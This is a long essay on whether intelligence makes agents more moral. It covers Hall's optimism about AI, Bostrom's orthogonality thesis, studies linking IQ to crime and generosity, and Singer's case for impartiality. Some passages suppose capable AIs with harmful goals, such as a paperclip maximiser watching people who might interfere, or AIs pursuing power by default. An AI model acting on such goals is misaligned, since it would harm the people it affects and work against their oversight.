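# Does greater intelligence produce greater morality? Reasoning, foresight and false dilemmas

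## What the claim says and how intelligence could affect conduct

Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether intelligence makes an agent more moral, and psychologists and AI researchers have since joined the debate. Socrates held that virtue is a form of knowledge, so nobody does wrong knowingly. In the eighteenth century, David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On that view, a person may understand a great deal and still want terrible things. The question now has practical importance because companies are building increasingly capable AI systems. If good conduct came with intelligence, these companies could worry less about what goals their systems have.

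A detailed case for optimism comes from J. Storrs Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI* (2007). Hall, a researcher in AI and nanotechnology, begins with human history. Forty thousand years ago people lived in tribes of a few hundred, more or less constantly at war, and today societies that span a continent live largely at peace. Human genes have hardly changed in that time, so Hall looks for the cause in ideas: "the reason we have gotten better is mostly because we have gotten smarter." He thinks AIs have a very good chance of going further and becoming more moral than people are. His main reasons are these:

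- Among humans, criminality goes with lower IQ.
- Lying, cheating and stealing pay only in the very short term, and a smarter agent is more likely to see this.
- Lawless countries are poor, while most of the wealth of rich ones lies in education, institutions and the rule of law.
- Trade benefits both sides even when one side is far more productive, so AIs would gain by dealing with people.
- An AI with no fixed lifespan has a long future to protect, and a very long time in which a hidden misdeed could come to light.
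- AIs could read the whole of moral philosophy, along with game theory, economics and history, and understand it better than people do.
- AIs could copy one another's experience directly, where each human has to learn most lessons afresh.
- Designers could leave out anger, sexual jealousy and the obedience that Stanley Milgram found in 1963, when ordinary people inflicted what they took for painful shocks because a scientist told them to.
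- AIs could keep track of far more partners than humans can, and so keep company with the honest ones.
- AIs may see their own motives more clearly than humans, who are good at deceiving themselves.

Several of these reasons have little to do with intelligence. A long life, a copied memory and an inability to feel anger are design features, and a machine with little intelligence could have all of them. Hall also warns that large differences in ability among AIs could remove the pressure to return favours, and he expects corporate AIs to start out selfish and aggressive.

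Critics have attacked Hall from both sides. Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI risk, took Hall to believe that a superintelligence would become moral without anyone working at it. Hall rejected that reading in *Superhuman Psychopaths*, published by the Foresight Institute in August 2009. He argued that conscience is a separate part of the human mind and that general intelligence, however advanced, will not do its job, so designers have to build it in. The AI researcher Peter Voss, in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, had made the opposite complaint about an earlier essay, that Hall failed to recognise how much morality depends on high-level intelligence. Hall's two commitments are compatible, since if people already had a conscience forty thousand years ago, better ideas could improve what they did with it. But the history is then relevant to AIs only if somebody first gives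 them a conscience.

### Intelligence, and three things people mean by morality

In research on people, intelligence means performance on cognitive tests, such as puzzles, vocabulary and memory for digits. Psychologists combine the results into a single score, the IQ, scaled so that the average is 100. Writers on AI usually mean skill at reaching goals. Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), counts prediction, planning and matching means to ends as intelligence. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), would prefer the word "efficiency", because he cares only whether an agent achieves its goals in varied situations, whatever goes on inside it.

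The two senses overlap, but a finding about one may not hold for the other. A test samples an hour or two of work at a desk, and a person who does well on it may still manage a career or a marriage badly. In his historical argument, Hall uses "intelligence" in a third sense, to mean the stock of ideas that a culture hands down. His point about criminals concerns the test scores of individuals within a single culture, so it supports the historical argument less than placing the two side by side suggests.

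Morality can refer to knowledge, motivation or conduct. Moral knowledge is the ability to tell what one ought to do, and moral motivation is the desire to do it. Moral conduct is what the agent does, which observers can judge by how honest it is and how much it harms or helps others. A con artist may have moral knowledge without the motivation, since he has to know what his victims regard as fair. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because he fears the inspector behaves well without much moral motivation. Someone who means well can still do harm by misjudging a dose of medicine.

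People easily assume that a more intelligent agent is also more moral. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), by the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett, reports nine studies with 3,895 participants on whether people infer morality from intelligence. In one study, 362 people in Britain read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI who suddenly became much more intelligent. Myers and Everett told them to understand intelligence strictly as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. The participants then gave higher ratings for moral knowledge, which Myers and Everett call "moral competence". That is reasonable enough, but they also gave higher ratings for the wish to help others, avoid harm and be fair, which nothing in the description supported. The second increase was about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread) for Tom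 and about one for OmegaAI. The result doesn't show how intelligent machines behave, but it suggests why the claim that greater intelligence produces greater morality can feel obvious without an argument.

### Guarantee, cause and correlation

"Smarter agents are more moral" can mean that intelligence guarantees morality, so that a sufficiently intelligent agent could not be wicked. It can also mean that greater intelligence causes some moral improvement, other things equal. Or it can mean only that the two correlate, so that the more intelligent members of some population behave better on average, for whatever reason.

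Hall holds the causal version. Some philosophers have defended the guarantee. Armstrong cites Alan Gewirth, who argued that any agent who fails to respect the freedom and well-being of other agents is being inconsistent. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on how to govern AI systems, accepts that smarter systems on average take better account of the people they affect. But it denies that intelligence amounts to wisdom, because an intelligent system may never evaluate whether its goal is worth pursuing.

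Intelligence can correlate with honesty without guaranteeing it. In an invented town of 100 adults, 50 have high test scores and 50 have low ones. Over ten years, 5 of the high scorers and 15 of the low scorers steal something. Intelligence and honesty correlate in this town, but five high scorers still stole. Armstrong makes the same point with a list of real scientists that runs from Charles Darwin, whom he considers very humanitarian, to Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who posted bombs to strangers.

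A correlation coefficient measures such a pattern on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, the two quantities rise together along a straight line; at −1, one falls along a straight line as the other rises; at 0, they have no straight-line relation. To compute it, one expresses each person's two values as distances from the group's averages in standard deviations, multiplies the two distances together, and averages the products over everyone. If a high score counts as 1 and a low score as 0, and a theft as 1 and no theft as 0, the town's coefficient is −0.25.

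A writer can accurately describe the correlation of −0.25 in ways that make it sound trivial or dramatic. A straight-line prediction from test scores would account for about 6 per cent of the variation in theft (the square of −0.25), so a score is a poor guide to whether a given neighbour steals. Yet the theft rate is three times as high among low scorers (30 per cent) as among high scorers (10 per cent).

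The correlation does not establish that intelligence causes the honesty. Suppose that 40 of the townspeople are poor, 10 of them high scorers and 30 low scorers, and that half of the poor in each group steal while nobody else does. This gives the same 5 and 15 thieves as before. But among the poor, high and low scorers are equally likely to steal, and the same is true among the rest. If poverty lowers test scores, for instance through worse schooling, and also drives people to steal, then it produces the whole correlation and intelligence has no effect on theft. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor influences two others and makes them correlate even though neither affects the other. Confounding may also explain Hall's evidence, because he remarks in passing that almost all career criminals are poor as well as less intelligent.

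The usual remedy is to compare people who are alike in the third factor, as the split by poverty does, but this can also mislead. Perhaps low scores kept some of the townspeople out of good jobs, and the poverty that followed led them to steal. Intelligence would then be a cause, acting through income, and comparing poor people only with each other would hide its effect. Both explanations fit the same figures, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as what happens when someone changes one factor and leaves the other alone.

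The same difficulty arises with machines. Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI models now tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they credit this largely to safety training, in which developers reward acceptable behaviour and test for unacceptable behaviour. If they are right, the correlation would weaken wherever developers built capable models without that training.

### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

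The best-known argument against the idea that intelligence guarantees morality is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so a position along one does not fix the position along the other. In Bostrom's examples, an enormously capable AI might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

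He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally, and he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complex for any agent to work with. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist.

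"Can exist" is a claim about what is possible, not about how common it is. A builder can put a house of any size on any plot, yet large houses still stand mostly on large plots. Similarly, the thesis denies that intelligence guarantees morality but allows a correlation between them, even a strong one. It also allows intelligence to have a causal influence on morality in some kinds of mind and not in others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the thesis this modest reading, on which being very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that an AI will care about human welfare or any other particular thing.

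The name encourages a stronger reading, since statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Myers and Everett state that the thesis is compatible with a positive correlation, but shortly afterwards infer from it that knowing how intelligent an AI is should provide "no diagnostic information" about its goals. That would follow only if intelligence and goals were statistically independent among the AIs that people build, which Bostrom's thesis does not establish. Whether they are independent depends on where the agents come from. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values develop together in evolved creatures, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. Such evidence can help show how often intelligence and decent goals go together, but it could not show that they must. Armstrong himself expects designers to aim at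 a narrow range of goals, and for them he reduces the thesis to a warning that high intelligence alone will not supply good goals.

### From intelligence to conduct

Several steps lie between an agent's intelligence and its actions, and intelligence may help at one step and do harm at another. Suppose an engineer finds a crack in the only bridge into a town.

She has to judge whether the crack endangers anyone and whether she owes the drivers a warning. Intelligence plainly helps with the first judgment and may help with the second. It may also help her find a respectable excuse for saying nothing.

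The engineer must also want to do what she judges right. Socrates would say that if she kept quiet, she did not really know it was wrong, but Hume would say that she could know it and not care. Being better at calculating loads would not, on Hume's view, make her care more.

Planning draws on foresight, the ability to predict consequences early enough to act on them. An engineer who knows that a bridge is cracked can work out how fast the crack will spread, and what will happen to her if the bridge falls and an inquiry finds her notes. Even if she cares nothing for the drivers, she may conclude that honesty serves her best. But if she is due to retire long before the bridge gives way, the same calculation can favor dishonesty.

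The engineer seems to have two choices: close the bridge, which cuts the town off from its hospital, or leave it open and risk a collapse. A more resourceful engineer might think of a weight limit and a temporary prop. Both were already in her option set, meaning the actions open to her whether or not she had noticed them. An earlier warning would have enlarged that set, because a crew could have repaired the bridge at night before the crack became dangerous. However, the search for options may also turn up immoral ones, such as forging an inspection record.

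Finally she has to act, perhaps against an employer who wants the matter dropped. Skill and standing matter a good deal at this stage, and if she has reached a senior post through her intelligence, more people depend on how she uses that post.

The moral value of a gain at one of these steps can depend on the others. Better planning makes a well-meaning engineer more useful but a corrupt one harder to catch. Counting offenders can therefore give false comfort. In *Beyond AI*, a Bayesian Investor Blog review of Hall's book, Peter (2007) wrote that the generally low intelligence of career criminals is reassuring only if the number of criminals is all that matters, since one relatively smart wrongdoer, such as Mao, can do enormous harm.

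## Intelligence and conduct in people: what the studies measure

Researchers have tested Hall's claim that criminality goes with lower IQ more thoroughly than any other part of his case. In Finland, Denmark and Sweden, the army tested young men when they came up for military service and the state kept their criminal records, so researchers could match test scores to criminal records for thousands of men at a time. Elsewhere, researchers have asked people in confidence about their offences, including those that never reached a court. They have studied generosity much less, often through laboratory games with small sums of money.

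### Test scores and criminal records

Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, compared the intelligence scores of 21,513 Finnish men born in 1987 with nine measures of offending from official records. The army had tested each man's verbal, mathematical and spatial reasoning and placed him on a nine-point scale. The psychologist James Thompson (2015), in *Dull minds and criminal acts*, quotes the main result that men in the lowest three bands were 3.6 times as likely as men in the top three to have a felony conviction by age 21. For violent crime, Thompson reads the gap between the bottom and top fifths as roughly tenfold. The three kinds of reasoning gave much the same pattern, so Schwartz and colleagues rejected the idea that weak verbal ability in particular leads to crime.

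The relation was mostly linear. In Finland, offending kept falling through the middle of the ability scale, rather than levelling off as it would if only very low ability mattered. The line bends a little at both ends. Men in the lowest band offended slightly less than the men just above them, perhaps because, as Thompson suggests, carers supervise some of them. The lowest band is also not the true bottom of the population because, as a commenter on his post pointed out, men whom the army exempted or sent home early never sat the test. At the top, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams describes a plateau or even a slight reversal in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*.

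The relationship between IQ and offending is more curved in American data. *What is the effect of IQ on offending?* uses the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth and reports less offending among both low and high scorers than among people in between. It also warns that the distribution of social and economic circumstances across the IQ range may limit how well statistical adjustment works. If hardly any poor children have very high scores, for example, a researcher has almost nobody to compare with the rich children who do.

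As in the invented town, the link between intelligence and offending can look weak or strong depending on the statistic used. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime* describes a study of 4,552 Danish men by the psychologist Terrie Moffitt and colleagues. The correlation between IQ and offending was −0.19, which means IQ accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in offending. Yet men with two or more offences by the age of twenty scored on average a full standard deviation (15 IQ points) below men with none. Both figures can be right because offenders are rare. If 5 per cent of a population offend, and they score on average a standard deviation below everyone else, the correlation is only about −0.21, since nearly all low scorers are also non-offenders.

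Intelligence also seems to matter more in some circumstances than in others. *Intelligence as a protective factor against offending* (Maria Ttofi, Farrington and colleagues, 2016) reviewed fifteen studies that had followed people over many years. Among young people already at high risk of offending, higher intelligence multiplied the odds of staying out of trouble (the number who do divided by the number who don't) by 2.32. Among those at low risk, it multiplied the odds by 1.33.

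Suppose, for example, that half of the less intelligent high-risk group stay out of trouble. Their odds of doing so are 1, and the odds for the more intelligent group are 2.32, so about 70 per cent of that group would stay out of trouble. If 80 per cent of the less intelligent low-risk group do so, the figure for their more intelligent peers rises only to 84 per cent. Even that small gain is uncertain, because the plausible range that Ttofi and her colleagues give for the low-risk odds ratio, 0.88 to 2.01, includes 1, which would mean no effect. The difference between the high-risk and low-risk groups is more certain, because chance alone would rarely produce one so large. But the underlying studies defined risk and protection in various ways, and Ttofi and her colleagues stress how much the methods differ.

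### Brothers with different scores

Poverty could produce these correlations even if intelligence had no effect on conduct, as it did in the invented town. So could boredom, if delinquent boys don't try on the test. In *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency* (1993), the psychologist Donald Lynam and colleagues tested both explanations among 13-year-old boys. The link between low IQ and delinquency held after they allowed for race, social class and how hard the boys appeared to try.

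The largest attempt to deal with confounding is a Swedish study, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012). It linked the army test scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 to their violent convictions up to 2009. Adjusting for family income, town size and whether the boy lived with a single mother barely changed the association between scores and convictions. But census data can miss much about a childhood, such as whether the parents were violent or ever read to their children. Frisell and colleagues therefore compared 119,195 pairs of full brothers who grew up together, because brothers share much of their childhood environment, including what was never recorded.

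In the model, each man has a hidden propensity to violence, which varies among men in a bell curve, and men above a certain threshold end up with a conviction. Across the population, each additional point on the nine-point ability scale was associated with a propensity 0.19 of a standard deviation lower. The association was weaker when brothers were compared with each other, and it shrank as they shared more background: 0.16 for half-brothers who grew up apart, 0.13 for half-brothers who grew up together and 0.10 for full brothers.

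If 5.5 per cent of men with average scores have a violent conviction, then at 0.19 per point the model predicts convictions for about 11 per cent of men one standard deviation (two points) below the average and 2.4 per cent of men one standard deviation above it. At 0.10 per point, the figures are about 8 and 3.6 per cent. The link is weaker, but the lower-scoring men are still more than twice as likely to have a conviction.

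When full brothers are compared, the coefficient falls to just over half its original size. This understates the remaining link, because a test score partly reflects luck on the day. Brothers tend to have similar abilities, so luck makes up a larger share of the difference between their scores than of the difference between two strangers' scores. This would shrink the coefficient even if family background had no influence on crime. Frisell and colleagues calculated that, with a plausibly reliable test and no confounding, the coefficient for full brothers should have been between 0.14 and 0.17. The observed 0.10 is roughly 60 to 70 per cent of that. They conclude that shared upbringing explains part of the link but not most of it.

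The association that remains after comparing brothers may not be an effect of intelligence. Full brothers differ in their genes, so comparing them does not remove the influence of traits in which they are only about as similar as they are in test scores. Frisell and colleagues mention impulsivity as a possible example. A boy who acts on impulse may learn less at school, do worse on the test and get into more fights. In that case, teaching him to solve puzzles would not make him fight less.

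### Whether clever offenders escape conviction

A conviction requires someone to report the offence, the police to find the offender and the prosecution to persuade a court. Clever offenders might be better at avoiding conviction. Frisell and colleagues think this probably explains part of their own result, because less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify, less deceptive and worse at handling an interrogation.

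In *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal*, Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz (2018) used a large American survey that has followed adolescents into adulthood. They found that respondents with higher verbal scores were more likely to avoid arrest for the crimes they had committed.

*Childhood predictors of successful self-reported delinquents* (Farrington, Bergstrøm and Jolliffe, 2023) shows why this finding is harder to interpret than it looks. It drew on a survey that had followed 411 boys from a working-class part of South London since the age of eight. Between the ages of 10 and 18, 246 of the boys admitted at least one of five property offences, ranging from vandalism and shoplifting to burglary. By age 26, 120 of these boys had a conviction of some kind and 126 did not. Of those with high verbal IQs, 73 per cent had escaped conviction, against 39 per cent of those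 with low verbal IQs.

But the high scorers had also committed fewer and less serious offences. Seventy per cent of the boys who had committed only minor offences escaped conviction, compared with 28 per cent of the serious offenders. Once Farrington and colleagues allowed for the number and seriousness of the offences, IQ no longer predicted who escaped conviction. School attainment still did, but they measured it partly by tests of verbal reasoning, so it overlaps heavily with IQ. Their statistical method adds the best predictor first and then tests whether the others improve the prediction. Because of the overlap, IQ may still have had an influence even though the method left it out.

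If the link existed only because more intelligent offenders were better at evading the police, delinquents who were never caught would score as well as non-delinquents. Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested this among 13-year-olds in New Zealand. Delinquents with and without police records did not differ significantly in IQ, and both groups scored below the non-delinquents. The encyclopedia article also describes a study by Lynam and colleagues of 430 boys in Pittsburgh, in which those who admitted serious offences, such as breaking and entering or selling drugs, had IQs about eight to ten points lower. *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* cites a systematic review that found the link in both official records and self-reports, with delinquents scoring about half a standard deviation below others.

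Self-reports can be wrong because people forget and lie. In the London survey, 141 boys denied all five offences, and Farrington and colleagues judged from court records that five of them should have admitted one. That is a low rate of concealment, but it counts only the lies that a court record could expose. Concealment could explain the whole IQ gap only if clever delinquents hid their offences from researchers far more often than other delinquents did.

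Differences in detection therefore probably exaggerate the gap in convictions but don't create it. Recent studies that rely on arrests have the same problem. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* (2024) followed young people for five years and found that a lower estimated IQ predicted rearrest for a felony. The researchers acknowledge that young people with higher estimated IQs may have taken fewer risks or may just have been caught less often.

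By contrast, in one study, described by the criminologist James Oleson in *Criminal Genius* (2016), 465 people with an average IQ of about 149 reported more offending than 756 controls with an average of about 115. The questionnaire covered 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide, and the high-IQ group admitted most of them at higher rates. In his endorsement of the book, David Farrington writes that, according to Oleson, people with high IQs are also more likely to avoid detection and punishment.

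Oleson's comparison is weak. He recruited the high-IQ group from a society for people with exceptional scores, from elite universities and from prisons, but his controls were all students, with no prisoners among them. The two surveys were seven years apart. Participants did not all take the same intelligence test, and Oleson estimated some scores from achievement tests, education or occupation. Above all, his controls were themselves well above average, so the study could not reveal the differences that Schwartz and colleagues found between the lower and middle parts of the scale. It can still cast doubt on the idea that offending keeps falling at the very top, where it also stops falling in the Finnish data.

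His figures for white-collar offences deserve more attention than the overall comparison. The share of people who admitted at least one such offence rose by about three percentage points with each higher IQ band. Some of these offences are trivial, such as copying copyrighted material, but others, such as tax fraud and illegal manipulation of accounts, are not. These offences also usually require a job with access to money or information. Police records of young men, most of whom have little money and no authority, are therefore almost no use for judging how clever people behave at fifty when they run a company.

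### Giving money away

Obeying the law is a low standard of conduct, since a person can do it without ever helping anybody. Experimenters often measure generosity with the dictator game, which *Overemphasized "g"* describes. One player receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to a second player, who has to accept the decision. Only about 40 per cent of players keep all the money, as somebody who cared about nothing else would. Most psychological research on such games concerns personality rather than intelligence, so there is much less evidence on intelligence and generosity than on intelligence and crime.

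Some studies link higher intelligence to more helpful behaviour. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* opens with a survey of earlier findings. In one study, people with better verbal ability were more likely to give to charity and gave larger amounts, even after the researchers allowed for income, wealth, education, health and personality. In another, from 2014, both verbal and mathematical ability were associated with volunteering and political involvement. In some experiments, more intelligent players also shared more. The survey introduces an argument that intelligent people are likely to be more helpful, so it is not a neutral summary. People with better verbal ability may also see more appeals for money, since charities often make them in writing.

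The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues reported a less flattering result in their 2014 paper *In Search of Homo economicus*. They looked for people who behave like Homo economicus, the economists' imaginary person who thinks only of his own gain. As *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* summarises the work, choices that maximised the player's own earnings went with higher IQ. The selfish players also seemed to take the money when they expected no later consequences and to think further ahead when they expected some. Behaving well because they expected consequences would count as moral conduct, but it would reveal little about moral motivation.

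Both findings can be true. In a hypothetical example, 100 high scorers and 100 low scorers each receive £10. Among the high scorers, 15 keep everything and 85 give away £4. Among the low scorers, 5 keep everything and 95 give away £3. The high scorers give more on average, £3.40 against £2.85, although three times as many of them give nothing. The average doesn't show how many people give nothing, and those are the people a cautious employer or voter most wants to identify.

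In the games, a player who misunderstands the rules may give money away by mistake, and people with low intelligence scores are presumably more likely to misunderstand. If clever players seem more selfish, that might be partly because they understand the rules better. The charity findings avoid this problem because most donors know they are giving money away. But those findings concern habits formed over years, in front of friends and colleagues, and experimenters deliberately remove most of that setting when they study a one-off choice in a laboratory.

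### Scientists and officials under the Nazis

People who argue about intelligence and morality often cite Nazi Germany. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that first-rate German scientists, such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert, despised the Nazis, and that the professors who supported them were mostly second-rate. But Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, campaigned for Hitler. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

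Like Armstrong's list of scientists, such cases show that intelligence does not guarantee moral conduct, but they cannot establish whether intelligent Germans were more or less likely than others to support the regime. That would require knowing what share of highly intelligent Germans supported it and what share of everyone else did, and a list of names identifies only some of the highly intelligent supporters.

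The names are also not a fair sample. The state recruited senior officials largely from university graduates, many of them in law, so a list of senior perpetrators would be full of educated men even if educated men were no worse than average. Among scientists, the regime drove out Jewish scholars whatever they thought of its policies, so their absence from the party is not evidence that insight kept them out of it. Critics who call the Nazi professors second-rate may also have lowered their opinion of the professors' minds after learning about their politics, which would create part of the correlation between the two. Lenard and Stark are useful cases because they won their Nobel Prizes in 1905 and 1919, before Hitler came to power.

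Degrees and prizes are poor measures of intelligence because they also reflect family money, ambition and willingness to please a professor. Some of those qualities may have made a career under a dictator more attractive.

### Which conduct follows intelligence, and in which minds

Low intelligence is most strongly linked to persistent offending that starts in childhood. *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* cites early work by Moffitt in which delinquents scored 8 IQ points below other young people on average. The gap was 17 points for those who had been in trouble since childhood, but only 1 point for those who went through a delinquent phase in adolescence.

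Intelligence is more weakly related to impulsive violence. According to a summary of *Analysis of the intelligence quotient and its contribution to reactive violence*, a review of 131 studies, the correlation between IQ and violence in response to provocation is −0.10. Violent people had an average IQ of about 95, compared with about 103 in the comparison group, and the difference was larger when the violent people also had a mental illness or personality disorder. There is no comparably settled figure for generosity. The evidence on planned dishonesty by people in responsible positions is weaker still, and Oleson's results raise the possibility that such dishonesty is more common among more intelligent people.

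Stewart-Williams suggests several reasons why intelligent people commit less crime. They may have more self-control, they may be better at weighing a quick gain against its later consequences, and they usually have better ways of getting what they want. Someone who can earn a good salary, for example, has less reason to rob a shop. None of these reasons requires intelligent people to care more about the people a crime would hurt, and all of them would be weaker if the crime were easy, lucrative and unlikely to be discovered.

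This matters for anyone who hopes to extend the human pattern to machines. In an online discussion, a sceptic compared the idea to rockets. Large rockets blow up less often than small ones, but nobody would build one a hundred times bigger than any before it and trust it to be safe because of its size. Another participant replied that the rocket case has an obvious explanation, since engineers test expensive rockets more carefully, whereas nobody tests more intelligent brains more carefully than less intelligent ones. On this view, people who deny that intelligence improves conduct still need to explain why the two go together in humans.

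It is reasonable to ask for an explanation of the pattern, but having one does not justify extending the pattern to AI. If clever people behave better because they have good jobs to lose, the pattern should extend to an AI only if the AI has something similar to lose. If they behave better because they have more self-control, the explanation assumes an agent whose impulses interfere with its better plans, and a machine with a harmful goal might have no such impulses to restrain.

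The human data also cover a narrow range of minds. The top band of the Swedish scale begins at an IQ of about 126 and has no upper limit, so it groups a good law student with the most brilliant person in the country. More importantly, people at both ends of the scale are otherwise much alike. Nearly all of them grew up depending on adults, can feel shame and pain, and live among people of roughly equal strength who can punish them. A study that compares humans with each other holds these things roughly constant, so it cannot measure how much the result depends on them. Ttofi and colleagues found that the apparent benefit of intelligence changed considerably between young people at high and low risk, and those two groups differ from each other far less than either differs from an AI.

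## Whether better reasoning gives better moral judgement

The studies of crime and generosity measure conduct, not whether intelligent people are better at judging what they ought to do. Better judgement might in turn improve conduct. A good reasoner might more accurately apply the principles she already holds, like the engineer who works out how fast a crack will spread. Reasoning might even give her better principles, for instance by convincing her that strangers matter as much as her friends.

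### From giving reasons to impartiality

The philosopher Peter Singer makes the best-known argument for the ambitious view in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He compares reasoning to an escalator whose top is out of sight. The people who first counted by cutting notches in a stick did not know that counting would lead to square roots and prime numbers. Singer thinks that ethics grew in a similar way out of the ordinary habit of explaining oneself to the neighbours.

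He begins with early humans in a small group who, like other social animals, help their relatives and return favours. Once they can talk, they can also challenge one another. Suppose a woman takes nuts that others have gathered but lets nobody take hers. When the others ask why, she has to give a reason that the whole group could accept, so she cannot just say that the arrangement benefits her. A warrior might claim that his skill in fighting earns him a larger share. He may say this only because it benefits him, but the claim still commits him to giving equally good fighters the same share, and to taking less himself when he grows weak.

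Singer then moves to a much stronger principle, that an ethical decision gives equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects. The warrior's rule applies to everyone alike but does not weigh their interests equally, so Singer has to reject it and every similar rule. He asks why anyone should accept such a rule. If the answer is that it leaves everyone better off, the good of all is the real principle and the rule is only a means to it. If its supporters merely like the rule, their liking is one preference to weigh alongside everybody else's. They might also say that the rule is simply true, whatever its effects, but in 1981 Singer found the idea of moral truths independent of what any creature wants too mysterious.

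Singer then uses consistency to extend the principle beyond the group. Within her own society, a person has accepted that "it benefits me" does not justify an action. "It benefits my society" has the same form, so she cannot consistently offer it as a justification to foreigners. The same reasoning extends to animals, because pain matters to a mouse as it does to a human, although Singer does not think that a mouse's life and a human's have equal value. He does not extend the principle to things that cannot feel, such as mountains, because nothing done to them matters to them.

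If reasoning moves people along this path, then better reasoners should get further along it, other things equal.

### Where an egoist can refuse

A consistent egoist can reject Singer's step from the reasons a person gives in public to the principles she lives by. When the group demands a reason it can accept, the egoist can give one she does not believe. Her private principle is to do whatever serves her own interests, and talking impartially serves them. Singer concedes that such a person, though a hypocrite, does not contradict herself. He therefore claims that reason leads a group towards impartial rules but influences each individual less strongly.

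Peter Singer later argued for a closer link between reason and morality. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018), he recalled being dissatisfied with his teacher R. M. Hare's theory. Hare held that anyone who uses moral words such as "ought" is committed to judging similar cases alike, whoever is involved. An egoist could avoid that commitment by not using moral words. Singer had come to think it more plausible that the equal importance of everyone's interests is a truth of reason, which careful thinkers can recognise much as they recognise truths of logic. An egoist who denied it would be making a mistake, although Singer allowed that rational aliens might recognise this truth and still eat us.

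This change of mind weakens Singer's 1981 argument. He had rejected rules such as "never lie", when held to apply whatever the consequences, partly because he found independent moral truths mysterious. If equal consideration can be such a truth, so can the ban on lying, and Singer has to show that his principle is more evident. He appeals to evolution, which can explain why people condemn incest even in an imaginary case where it harms nobody, even if that reaction is mistaken. Evolution would not obviously favour the belief that strangers matter equally, yet thinkers in many cultures have arrived at something like it. Singer's examples include Confucius, the Indian epic *Mahabharata*, Jesus and the Roman Stoics.

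The agreement is looser than the similar wording suggests. Leviticus commands people to love their neighbours as themselves, but in a passage Singer also quotes, it lets the Hebrews keep foreigners, though not other Hebrews, as slaves for life.

Consistency is also a limited guide, because a person can see that two of her views clash without knowing which to give up. Suppose a villager condemns favouritism among her neighbours but notices that she favours them over foreigners. She might start to care about foreigners, or she might conclude that morality was only ever a bargain among neighbours and doesn't cover anyone else. Singer replies that reasoning extends beyond the purpose for which it first arose. This is convincing for arithmetic, where nobody can choose whether seven is prime, but in ethics it persuades only someone who already thinks impartiality is the point of morality.

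### Breadth, depth and limited resources

Even people who agree that everyone's interests count equally may not know whether to build a dam. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats working out the answer as a computing problem. Moral breadth is, roughly, how many beings and relationships an agent keeps track of, and moral depth is how far ahead it traces the consequences of their interactions. Because memory, time and computing power are limited, an agent that increases either one must eventually reduce the other.

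In the mathematical version, breadth (*b*) is the number of separate parties plus the number of links between them, and depth (*H*) is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Representing the parties and their links takes α*b* resources, and simulating what happens to them takes β*bH*ᵖ. The total, α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ, must not exceed the resources the agent has. The numbers α and β scale the two terms, and *p*, which is at least 1, sets how steeply the second term rises with depth.

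Suppose a village council has a budget of 120, and α, β and *p* all equal 1, so that looking *H* steps ahead with a breadth of *b* uses *b* × (1 + *H*) of the budget. Five households that all affect one another have ten links between them, which makes a breadth of 15, so the council can look seven steps ahead. Ten such households have 45 links and a breadth of 55, so the council can look only one step ahead. It could group the ten households into five pairs and look seven steps ahead again, but it would have to treat both households in each pair identically.

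Kanwal and colleagues show how such limits can reverse a decision. In their invented social network, two extremists are connected to two moderates only through a fifth user. A moderator can penalise only the extremists or penalise the fifth user too. The scores below represent the harm from polarisation and disagreement as negative numbers, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Steps the moderator looks ahead | Penalise the extremists only | Penalise the go-between too |
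|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

At first the harsher policy looks better because it stops extremism from spreading. But it also makes the go-between resentful, and the resentment slowly spreads to everyone. A moderator who looks only two steps ahead misses this and chooses the worse policy. A moderator who looks far ahead but groups the go-between with the extremists also chooses it, because he cannot penalise them separately. The example shows that shallow reasoning can mislead a well-meaning agent, but not how often this happens, because Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers themselves.

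On this account, a more intelligent agent has a larger budget and can usually get closer to the best decision. But Kanwal and colleagues assume that the agent already has the right moral objective. An AI that wanted only paperclips would also benefit from keeping track of more people and looking further ahead, since people might interfere with its factories. The framework therefore supports the claim that intelligence helps an agent apply good principles, but it has no bearing on Singer's claim about the principles themselves.

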